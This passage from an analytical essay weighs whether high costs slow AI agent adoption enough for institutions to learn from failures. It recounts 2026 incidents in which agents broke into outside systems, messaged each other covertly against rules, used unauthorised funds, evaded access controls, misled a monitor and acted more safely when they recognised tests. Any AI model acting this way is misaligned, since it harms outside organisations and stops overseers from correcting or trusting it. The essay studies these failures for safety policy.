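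The researchers then offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the technology. Adoption rose significantly. No price cut could have ended the delay, but a payment that was small for the firm overcame it by slightly changing who gained. This weakens the hope that slow organisations will hold agents back for years. Uber went further in removing the same obstacle when it ranked its engineers by how much they used AI.

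### Differences between countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, including railways, telephones and computers, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Few countries recorded when a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards. Use rises steeply when a technology is new to a country and then flattens, so the bend in the curve shows roughly how long the country has had it. A draft of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) attributes 54% of the variation in adoption lags to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries.

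*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and electric cars, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lags have become much shorter. Electricity took 49 years on average to reach a country, personal computers 14, the internet 6 and 4G mobile networks 2.

These figures measure when a technology arrives, which hardly matters for agents because a new model is available on its release day almost anywhere its developer does business. The record of earlier technologies gives less reason to expect use to spread quickly after arrival. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries had been catching up in the date of arrival while falling further behind in how widely they used what arrived. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing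 countries use a technology about half as intensively as rich ones, though they have caught up on recent mobile networks. Use of Claude already varies widely between countries. Appel and colleagues found that it was 4.6 times what the working-age population would predict in Singapore, and a fifth of what it would predict in Nigeria.

The spread of a technology within a country or an industry is more relevant to the cost-barrier argument. The table gives the adoption windows that Manuelli and Seshadri collected from earlier studies. The last column converts each window into an annual rate, assuming that the same fraction of the remaining potential users adopts every year.

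| Technology | Adoption window | Remaining users who adopt each year |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, fastest areas | 4 years | 42% |
| Hybrid corn, slowest areas | 12 years | 17% |
| Average of 21 innovations | 15 years | 14% |
| Most of 265 innovations | 15 to 30 years | 7 to 14% |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 years | 8% |
| Steam locomotives | 54 years | 4% |

The adoption model in the previous section assumed that each year firms start using agents for half of the remaining worthwhile tasks, which is faster than anything in the table. At that rate, an overnight tenfold price cut raised adoption from 10% to 35% in a year. Adoption would reach 31% in that time at the pace of the fastest corn areas, and 18% at the pace of the slowest. After five years it would be 57% and 40% respectively, and in both cases it would eventually approach the same 60%.

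Most of these windows overstate the delay caused by reorganisation, because they include years when the technology was too expensive or too crude to be worth adopting. Corn gives the best estimate of the delay caused by hesitation alone, because good seed was already on sale and profitable. That delay was 4 to 12 years, longer than the window of about three years that agents would have if falling prices were the only factor.

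### Chatbots and delegated work

Generative AI seems to be spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Appel and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023. They say the internet took about five years to reach the adoption level AI reached in two. The first mass-market personal computer went on sale in 1981, and most American homes didn't have a computer until about twenty years later.

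A chatbot is easy to start using, because a new user already has a computer or phone and only has to type. An employee can try one without telling anybody and stop just as easily. The 40% therefore includes light users, such as people who have asked a chatbot to improve an email. That figure is about four times the share of firms that told the Census Bureau that year that they used AI. The two surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but a gap that wide suggests that many employees had started using AI before their employers had reorganised anything.

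Delegation is also growing, from a lower level. Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude app conversations in which a person handed over a whole task, with little back and forth, rose from 27% to 39% in the roughly eight months to August 2025. A newer model classified the conversations in the last sample, but the share still rose significantly when they repeated the classification with the older model. They couldn't tell whether people delegated more because Claude had improved or because they had learned to trust it.

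When someone gives a task to a chatbot, they read the answer and decide what to do with it, so the firm doesn't need the permissions, monitoring and accountable owner that an agent needs. Chatbot adoption shows how fast people take up AI without this work, so it is a poor forecast for uses that require it.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that this work will take a long time. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a capability, building products on it and getting those products adopted. They expect adoption to move only as fast as organisations can change, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because users and regulators there demand evidence before relying on a system. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they attribute the delay mainly to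 the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. They limit the argument to the economy, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

The journalist Derek Thompson thinks they underrate AI's dangers but agrees with them about jobs. He points to average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment in some occupations that seemed easy to automate. This fits slow diffusion, but it would also fit the early stage of fast diffusion. Factories had used electric motors for more than thirty years before manufacturing productivity rose sharply.

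Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that the cost barrier matters little. If organisations determine how quickly agents spread, adoption would be slow at almost any price, and society would have time to learn how to use agents safely. There are three serious objections to this argument.

One difference between agents and earlier technologies is that a developer can copy software to every customer at once. Corn breeders had to breed new hybrids for each area, which delayed adoption in the South by more than ten years, and motor makers had to build each motor. Agents have no such delay, except when chips run short. But once a firm has an agent, someone still has to collect the background information it needs there, which is the closest equivalent to local breeding.

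Another objection is that agents can do part of the integration themselves. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, an agent can write the code that connects two old databases, draft tests for its own work and search ten years of procedures for conflicts. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI may speed up its own spread by taking over from the skilled workers who used to figure out how to apply new technologies. This is the most important objection because it concerns the delay that lasted longest in factories. It is also plausible, since programming is what agents do best. But an agent can't decide who is to blame when it makes a mistake or persuade a department to give up half its staff, and nobody has yet measured how much time agents save on the rest of the integration.

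The third is that new firms have no old processes to change. With electrification, the big gains came when companies built new factories instead of converting old ones. A new factory took land, machinery and a lot of capital, while a bookkeeping service that runs on agents could open with a few people and some rented computing. New firms would still have to find customers, and those in insurance or medicine would also need a licence, so they are likely to shorten the delay most in lightly regulated work. They would also start without experienced clerks who can spot a wrong payment.

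Given these objections, office work is unlikely to repeat the thirty-year electrification of factories. The objections are much less convincing for hospitals and power plants, where proving safety takes time even when software is easy to copy and programming is cheap.

### What the curves can predict

People often forecast a technology's spread by fitting a logistic curve to its first few years. These forecasts are unreliable because the early data contain almost no information about where adoption will level off. The table extends two curves that both exactly match the Census Bureau's figures for the share of American firms using AI, which were 3.7% in September 2023 and 10% in October 2025.

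| Date | Ceiling of 100% of firms | Ceiling of 30% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 16% | 14% |
| October 2028 | 34% | 23% |
| October 2030 | 59% | 27% |

After a year the curves are about one percentage point apart, less than the usual noise in a survey, but one ends with more than three times as many users as the other. The Bureau's 24% figure for October 2026 comes from its newer, broader question, so it doesn't belong on either curve.

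Counting firms also misses how heavily each one uses agents, since a company with one agent and a company with ten thousand both count as adopters. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the spread of technologies doesn't follow a logistic curve when the measure includes how intensively people use them. The number of failures depends more on how much work agents do than on how many firms have one, and the amount of work can keep climbing steeply after the number of firms levels off.

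An adoption curve also assumes that the product and its price will keep changing much as they did before. Tractors improved over decades, but if an agent's time horizon keeps doubling every three months, it will grow sixteenfold in a year. A curve fitted to adoption in 2025 would then reflect demand for much weaker agents than those available a year later. Similarly, a curve fitted to Pakistan's use of solar power before 2022 would not have accounted for the jump in grid electricity prices.

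The older histories are more useful for predicting the order of adoption. Corn farmers, factory owners and tractor buyers all moved first where the gain was largest and the change easiest, and businesses using agents have so far done the same. National averages can also mislead. The corn curve for the whole United States rose more gradually than Iowa's because it combined Iowa, which started in 1936, with places like parts of Alabama, which started after 1948. A national figure for agents could similarly hide rapid adoption within one trade.

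## How institutions learn from failures, and how long it takes

Slow adoption makes agents safer only if people use the time to find faults and fix them. Somebody has to notice a failure, report it, find the cause and correct it, and the correction then has to reach everyone else who uses the agent. All of this happened after the insurer's double payment, but the process can stop at any step.

### How many runs it takes to see a failure

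Suppose an agent fails in a particular way at random, once in n runs on average. The chance of not seeing the failure in N runs is (1 − 1/n)^N, or roughly e^(−N/n), which drops to 5% when N is about 3n. So people have to watch about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure.

The table applies this to a small deployment and a large one, assuming that discovery happens at the 95% point and correction takes another 180 days.

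| | 1,000 runs a day | 100,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a 95% chance of seeing the failure | 300 days | 3 days |
| Failures expected by then | 3 | 3 |
| Failures expected during the 180-day response | 1.8 | 180 |
| Correction in force | Day 480 | Day 183 |

The large deployment is corrected almost ten months sooner but has about 178 more failures. Slow adoption thus limits harm but also delays discovery. It prevents failures only between discovery and correction, because finding the fault takes the same number of runs at any speed. A cost barrier therefore prevents the most harm where institutions are slow to act. If they could correct the fault in a day, the large deployment would have only one more failure after discovery.

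These figures hold use constant. If use doubled every three months, the small deployment would have about 4 failures during the response and the large one about 390.

People also miss many failures. If they notice only a share s of them, discovery takes about 3n/s runs. Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly rejects one claim in 100,000, and one in twenty of the affected customers complains. The insurer then needs 6 million claims to have a 95% chance of receiving a complaint. That takes 60 days at the faster rate and more than 16 years at the slower one, and about 60 customers lose valid claims either way. A single complaint may also look like bad luck. If an investigator suspected a fault only after the third complaint, a 95% chance of reaching that point would take about 630,000 claims, even if every affected customer complained.

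Very rare failures are unlikely to appear while agents are expensive. The adoption window estimated earlier is about three years. At 1,000 runs a day, that comes to 1.1 million runs, enough to reveal most failures more common than 1 in 365,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million runs would take 82 years to find at that pace, so people would probably discover it only after the price had fallen and use had grown.

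A developer can pay for test runs itself to look for rare faults, rather than wait for customers to encounter them. At Stakenborg's $17.60 per hour of human work, 300,000 hour-long test runs would cost about $5.3 million in computation, or $1.5 million after a 71% price fall. High prices therefore slow the search for rare faults as well as the use of agents. A laboratory can study an expensive system with a few copies, as Ord says, but only if the failure is common enough to appear in those few.

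### Steamboats, airliners, petrol and asbestos

American steamboats took decades to become safer, even though boiler explosions were impossible to overlook. The boiler of the *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River in 1816, and an explosion in New York harbour in 1824 led Congress to look into the problem. In 1830 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia began federally funded experiments on why boilers burst, and it reported in 1836. Two years later an explosion on the *Moselle* at Cincinnati killed about 150 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety act that summer.

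The Act of 1838 required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, but it set no proper standard for the inspections or the inspectors. Explosions continued. By around 1850 there were more than 700 steamboats on the western rivers, up from fewer than 100 in 1820. The Act of 1852 created a federal inspection service, required pressure tests and made engineers on passenger boats obtain licences. Deaths from explosions then fell, although the law left out freight boats and ferries. Engineers had known a good deal about the causes since 1836, so the last 16 years of delay before the 1852 Act were mostly political.

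Commercial aviation later learned much faster, partly by collecting reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

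The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting safety problems in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in April 1976. NASA removes the names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The FAA also gave airlines about a year to fit large airliners with devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

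Aviation still sometimes corrects failures too slowly. Regulators issued new instructions to pilots nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, but they let the model keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and within days regulators around the world had grounded the model. The two crashes killed 346 people.

People quickly noticed that lead poisoning could kill workers who made the additive for leaded petrol, but took half a century to act on the less obvious harm from longer exposure. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive. Sales stopped in 1925 while a government committee investigated, and resumed in 1926 after it found no good grounds for a ban. The committee had studied workers for only a few months, and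 it warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious disease. But the industry paid for most of the research that followed. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol only in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Britain took even longer to act on asbestos. A factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about the dust in 1898, but the first rules to control it in factories came in 1931. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Cancers often appear decades after someone breathes in the fibres, by which time the victim may have changed jobs several times.

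An agent that wipes a customer's database is like a boiler explosion, because the victim knows at once and can usually say what caused it. An agent that turns down slightly too many valid claims is more like leaded petrol. If prices stayed high for two or three years, institutions as good as aviation's would have time to deal with failures like the wiped database. The extra time would do little about the rejected claims unless somebody went looking for the harm, since even seventy years of widespread use didn't settle the matter for leaded petrol in the United States.

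### The agent failures of 2026

The most serious case that OpenAI has described began on 12 May 2026, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents in a shared software store, though the developers had not allowed the agents to communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw such messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in early July didn't know how much the messages mattered. Staff finished rebuilding the store on 8 July, and agents got back onto the internet the same day.

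Starting on 11 July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on the 19th, 68 days after the first message, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on the 21st. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't run it on these tests. The current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools.

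Staff then searched old records and found more incidents. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an agent working on a task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, but the email sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator four days later.

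OpenAI thus knew of the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and the agency took five days to check the information. The prime minister made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published five days later, admits that the company should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer then flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

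*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports the first cases that OpenAI published, on 17 September, under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosures page listed 19 cases by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. One agent paid for something it needed for a task with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. Another got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An AI grader marking its work didn't consistently treat this as a problem.

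Some failures went unreported because of how OpenAI classified them. The company disclosed nothing specific about agents that had edited a wiki until an outside report exposed the case. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company says it considered the edits similar to misbehaviour it had already described in its research. SiliconANGLE adds that OpenAI had historically treated such behaviour largely as a research question. The Hugging Face breach, by contrast, went through the ordinary procedure for security incidents, and the public heard about it within days.

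OpenAI's announcement of 21 July also prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The tests asked Claude models to break into simulated systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models broke into real organisations. Anthropic notified them on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

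Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Unlike the rare failures in the table, these weren't randomly distributed. All six runs used environments from the same partner, and four were attempts at the same exercise. A million runs in a properly sealed environment might have produced no such failures.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident as serious.

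| Failure | Happened | Developer found it | Made public | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | From 11 July, with signs from 12 May | 19 July | 21 July | Wider monitoring and stricter isolation, announced 26 August |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 23 September | Agency repairing the portal by 14 September |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October | Live internet blocked in training and tests by mid-October |
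| Anthropic: three test incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Tests paused 23 July, new safeguards described 31 August |
| Anthropic: fourth test incident | January | August | 9 September | Same safeguards |

In every row, finding the failure took longer than making the first changes in response. Developers had saved all the run records they needed, but nobody had read them, so more use of the agents would not have helped. Cheaper computation would have helped, because models now do most of the reading. All five cases happened in the developers' own training and tests, where no customer was comparing an agent's price with a wage.

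Anthropic took longer to diagnose its incidents than to find them. On 30 July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew that judgment six weeks later, after its researchers had rerun the models from points in the middle of the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, mostly carried on even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the fault as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

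Corrections can also fall behind development. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by the spring its teams were producing training environments faster than the company could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Afterwards, human reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

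### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours from January 2027. These deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't speed up its discovery.

OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach on 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. If these deadlines had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August under California's rule or 15 August under New York's, which is 14 or 26 days earlier than it did. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI recording it.

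Even that assumes the laws would have applied. California's definition of a critical incident covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A breach that exposed a portal's program files and hurt nobody probably falls outside it. The reports also go to the state, which is not required to pass them on to an agency in Canberra.

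Aviation's reporting system is useful largely because it collects near misses. A definition based on deaths would have excluded the United crew's report, which could have saved the TWA flight. OpenAI's published cases come closer to this kind of reporting than either law does, but publication is voluntary and the company chooses which cases to include.

### Which lessons carry over to stronger agents

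A lesson learned in 2026 is much more useful if it still applies to the agents of 2028. Anthropic was already testing two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, by the time it published its revised diagnosis of Mythos 5.

Lessons about organisations carry over best to new agents because they depend least on how capable the agent is. OpenAI has set clearer rules for who must hear about a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agency that reads its security inbox every hour will benefit whichever model next appears in its systems. But a more capable agent may do more damage in 30 minutes, so the limit may need to be shorter.

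Repairs outside the AI system also tend to last. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes to AI systems and their availability from adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given capability once it has spread. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. Closing the hole in the Medicare portal is a defence, and it also works against other developers' agents and human intruders. But a single repair is a weak defence against an agent that keeps looking for another way, as OpenAI found on 8 July. Several independent barriers should work better, and Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one.

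How one model behaves is a poor guide to how another will. Anthropic built a simulation of its incidents in which a model could complete the task only by exceeding its permitted limits, and ran each model 150 times. The table shows the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
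|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Mythos 5 behaved badly much more often than the Opus 4 models, and its successors did so less often, so someone who had studied only the earlier models would have misjudged the later ones. The measured rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

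A single incident is an even poorer guide. In July, Anthropic took some comfort that the newest of its models involved in the three incidents had stopped when it recognised a real target. When researchers reran that moment, the model carried on most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck.

The lower rates for the newer models may not mean that they are safer outside a test. In the simulation, they took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake, which it was. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, faced the same difficulty after its own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute disclosed this on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.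 According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. If they behave better because they recognise the test, institutions will learn less from testing as models improve.

A failure that occurs in nine runs out of 43 is easy to find with the right test. Thirteen runs give a 95% chance of seeing it, and even a very expensive agent could be run that many times. Anthropic's earlier tests missed this kind of behaviour because none combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. For failures like this, the main limit is thinking of a good test, so extra years help if researchers use them to do that.

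Confidence in monitoring may not carry over either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, finds none in which the agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. Routine monitoring could have caught them all. But a case that got past every monitor would probably not be in the catalogue, which also warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse ones. Anthropic has already had a monitor partly fail in this way. When it ran a newer monitor over the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

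Knowing what causes a failure should help developers more than knowing which model had it. Anthropic suspected that models learn to cross boundaries when flawed training tasks reward cheating, and tested this by training a version of Claude on 80 such tasks. That version carried out a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did. The experiment gives developers a reason to fix flawed training tasks for later models too. It doesn't explain every failure, since Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

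The Hugging Face breach also depended on having many agents. They shared discoveries, divided the work and took instructions from one another, and some dropped their objections after another agent told them to go ahead. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. A developer can reproduce such conditions by paying for enough agents at once. A firm that can afford only one agent will not see this kind of failure, and may first encounter it when the price falls and it buys a hundred.

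## Where a cost barrier gives little protection

According to the cost-barrier argument, a high price limits the number of agents and gives whoever pays for a run a reason to watch it. Both effects depend on the buyer caring about the cost, and some of the most dangerous buyers don't care about it.

### Cheap runs and supervision

According to the forum post behind the figure of $17.60 an hour, firms watch expensive runs because failures cost them money. They cut the work into short pieces and step in early. Once a run costs almost nothing, a person's time costs more than another attempt, so the firm leaves the agent to try again.

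The post's example is a task that would take a person ten hours, with an agent that costs $0.05 a step and a reviewer who costs $150 an hour. The agent takes 80 steps per hour of human work, so an attempt costs $40. An agent with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds half the time, so each success costs $80 in computation on average, about as much as half an hour of the reviewer's time. The cheapest course is to let the agent run, check only the final result and start again if it's wrong.

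The money a supervisor saves depends on the price of each step. If a supervisor can recognise a failing attempt halfway through and stop it, this saves a quarter of the computation on average, because half of all attempts fail.

| | $0.22 a step | $0.05 a step |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a ten-hour task | $176 | $40 |
| Average saving per attempt from stopping failures halfway | $44 | $10 |
| Reviewer's time that the saving pays for | 18 minutes | 4 minutes |

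The firm has much less reason to watch the cheaper run. But even at $0.22, the saving is worth far less than the two hours a 20% check takes. An expensive run justifies only a few glances at the agent's progress, so a firm that supervises more closely must have another reason.

Prices could soon be this low. At the 71% annual fall estimated earlier, a $0.22 step costs $0.05 after about 14 months.

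The main danger in an unwatched run is damage that doesn't show in the finished work, such as a changed file or a connection to a system the task didn't need. The post assumes this happens in roughly 5% of ten-hour runs, but it has no data on side effects. The Weibull formula gives the chance that a run fails and doesn't predict what a failing agent does along the way. Finishing 1,000 tasks takes about 2,000 runs, which would leave about 100 side effects at a 5% rate but only two at 0.1%.

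Suppose a two-hour review costs $300 and would catch every side effect. At the 5% rate, the review pays for itself if the average side effect costs the firm more than $6,000. At 0.1%, the average side effect has to cost more than $300,000. Neither threshold depends on the price of computation, so a firm that paid for all the damage its agents did would have the same reason to look for side effects whether a step cost $0.22 or $0.05.

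Firms often don't pay for all the harm their agents cause. If an agent copies another organisation's records, most of the harm falls on that organisation. When computation is expensive, a firm monitors its agents to protect its own budget, and this incidentally gives outsiders some protection, which they lose when computation becomes cheap.

According to the post, the problem is likely to be worst if investment in AI collapses. The post cites the telecommunications bust of 2001 as a precedent. Companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and four years later 85% of American broadband capacity was still idle and bandwidth prices had fallen by over 90%. After a similar bust in AI, the owners of idle chips might sell computing for little more than the price of the electricity. Developers would train fewer new models, but firms would run more of the existing ones, with less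 supervision. The glut would probably be shorter than the one in fibre, because chips go out of date in about five years, while buried cable lasts for decades.

### Do customers punish firms that stop checking?

The same post gives a reason to think firms will keep checking their agents' work. In its example, a firm that sells two-week jobs makes $8,492 on each one without human review and $3,259 with it. But an agent finishes a two-week job in two to four days, so each client might receive ten in a month. If the firm skips review, 98% of its clients get at least one visibly bad job in that time, and some of them leave.

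The post simulates two such firms, each starting with 100 clients. If 10% of the clients who notice a bad job leave that month, the firm that checks is earning more each month by about month 7 and has earned more in total by month 15. After two years, the other firm has seven clients left. If 30% leave, the firm that checks has earned more in total after about seven months. The post calls these dates illustrative because the departure rates are invented.

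The result depends on the agent being very unreliable. For 98% of clients to see a bad job among ten, they must find about a third of all jobs bad. If clients objected to only one job in a hundred, about 10% of clients would see a bad job in a month. If a tenth of those left, the firm would lose about 1% of its clients, which it could easily replace. So as agents improve, clients put less pressure on firms to check the agents' work, though the remaining failures may be no less serious.

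Customers also react only to what they receive. A client who gets a good report has no reason to leave, even if the agent damaged a stranger's database while writing it, so the argument about customers does little to answer the worry about side effects. The post itself adds that a client who buys one audit a year learns too slowly to discipline the seller, and that a firm using agents internally has no outside customer to lose.

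Firms can also replace the human reviewer with an AI one. In the post's example, an AI reviewer would catch 90% of an agent's failures if the two made unrelated mistakes, but it catches 45% because they tend to make the same ones. If the agent is right half the time, about 64% of the work that passes review is good. A better agent might satisfy nearly every customer while the same reviewer still missed many of the failures that customers couldn't see.

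### Users who hardly notice the price

The insurer in the opening example compared an agent's price with a clerk's. Other users compare it with a result worth millions.

When an agent with a five-hour horizon attempts a task that would take a person a week, each attempt costs $704 in computation and has a 5.1% chance of success, so a success costs about $13,700. An employer who can hire a person for $6,000 has no reason to use the agent, but the price may not deter a thief. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a fraudulent bank transfer of $1.5 million, which criminals attempted after breaking into a customer's email account and making fake phone calls. The bank stopped it with help from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. If an agent could carry out such a theft, the proceeds of one success would pay for more than a hundred.

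The thief doesn't need a reviewer either, because it's easy to see whether the money has arrived. Checking an agent's work sets a minimum cost for a firm, but not for a crime whose success is obvious.

Cost still protects victims with little to steal. Nobody would spend $13,700 to rob a small clinic of $2,000. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities have long got by with weak security partly because skilled attackers were scarce. As attacks get cheaper, these organizations become worth attacking. A gradual fall in price therefore gives some potential victims of crime time to prepare, but the richest targets get the least time.

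States are even less sensitive to cost. By the forum post's figures, running 50 agents around the clock costs $7.6 million a year at $0.22 a step. If each agent attempts a separate one-week job, two or three of the 50 succeed with a five-hour horizon, and 25 succeed with a forty-hour horizon. An intelligence agency can discard the failures. According to the post, it would probably run short of people who can plan and coordinate the work long before it ran short of money.

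AI developers use their strongest models before anyone else and run them on their own chips. They also weigh the cost against the value of getting the next model sooner, which is larger than a wage. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect the companies that spend the most on computing to encounter most dangerous capabilities first. This fits the 2026 incidents described earlier, in which agents broke into outside systems during developers' own training and tests.

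The cost-barrier argument assumes that the first stage of adoption is small and therefore fairly harmless. A high price keeps that stage small, but it also changes who takes part. As an invented example, suppose agents could do 10,000 ordinary tasks and 100 attacks, each worth more than $10,000 to the attacker. If the ordinary tasks vary in value as in the earlier adoption model, agents do a tenth of them at a price of $137 and nine-tenths at $2.92.

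| Price per task | Ordinary tasks done | Attacks | Attacks as a share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $137 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| $2.92 | 9,000 | 100 | 1% |

The higher price prevents 8,000 ordinary tasks but no attacks. Real attackers vary more than in this example, and a high price deters some of them, as in the clinic example. But the users who remain are those with the most at stake, so the first serious failure may well come while agents are still too expensive for an insurer to use.

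The period when few can afford agents is also a bad one to learn from. Unlike the insurer, an attacker whose agent fails tells nobody. A state will probably keep its failures secret, and outsiders mostly hear of a developer's failures from the developer. The few ordinary firms that can afford agents report mild faults, which could lead regulators to underestimate the risks.

A small first stage does have one advantage. If only a handful of companies can afford to build the strongest models, a government can inspect them directly. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring these companies to test for dangerous capabilities, share what they find and submit to monitoring of large deployments, and think this could address the most severe risks, at least for a time. The cost of training keeps the number of companies small, but this protection also depends on someone inspecting them.

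### Access and performance

Misuse depends on the cost of getting a private copy of a model as well as the cost of running an agent. A criminal with a private copy doesn't have to get past the safeguards and monitoring that a developer applies to the agents it rents out.

Pilz and colleagues describe how the cost of training changes, using a simple relationship:

performance = f(investment)

The function f rises over time because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need less computation. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given amount of money also buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders reach higher performance (the performance effect).

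In the clearest example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. To illustrate, the table applies that rate to a hypothetical capability that costs $100 million when it first appears.

| Training budget | Years until the budget is enough |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 |
| $10 million | 1.7 |
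| $1 million | 3.5 |
| $10,000 | 7 |

When the company with $10 million catches up, the one with $100 million can train a model that would originally have cost $1 billion. It can use that model for defence, for example to find security holes in widely used software before criminals do. Pilz and colleagues give several reasons why this benefit of the performance effect might fail to appear. A leader's advantage shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Some fields, perhaps including biology, may favour the attacker so strongly that even a better model can't supply a defence. And a developer may not discover what its model can do until after releasing it.

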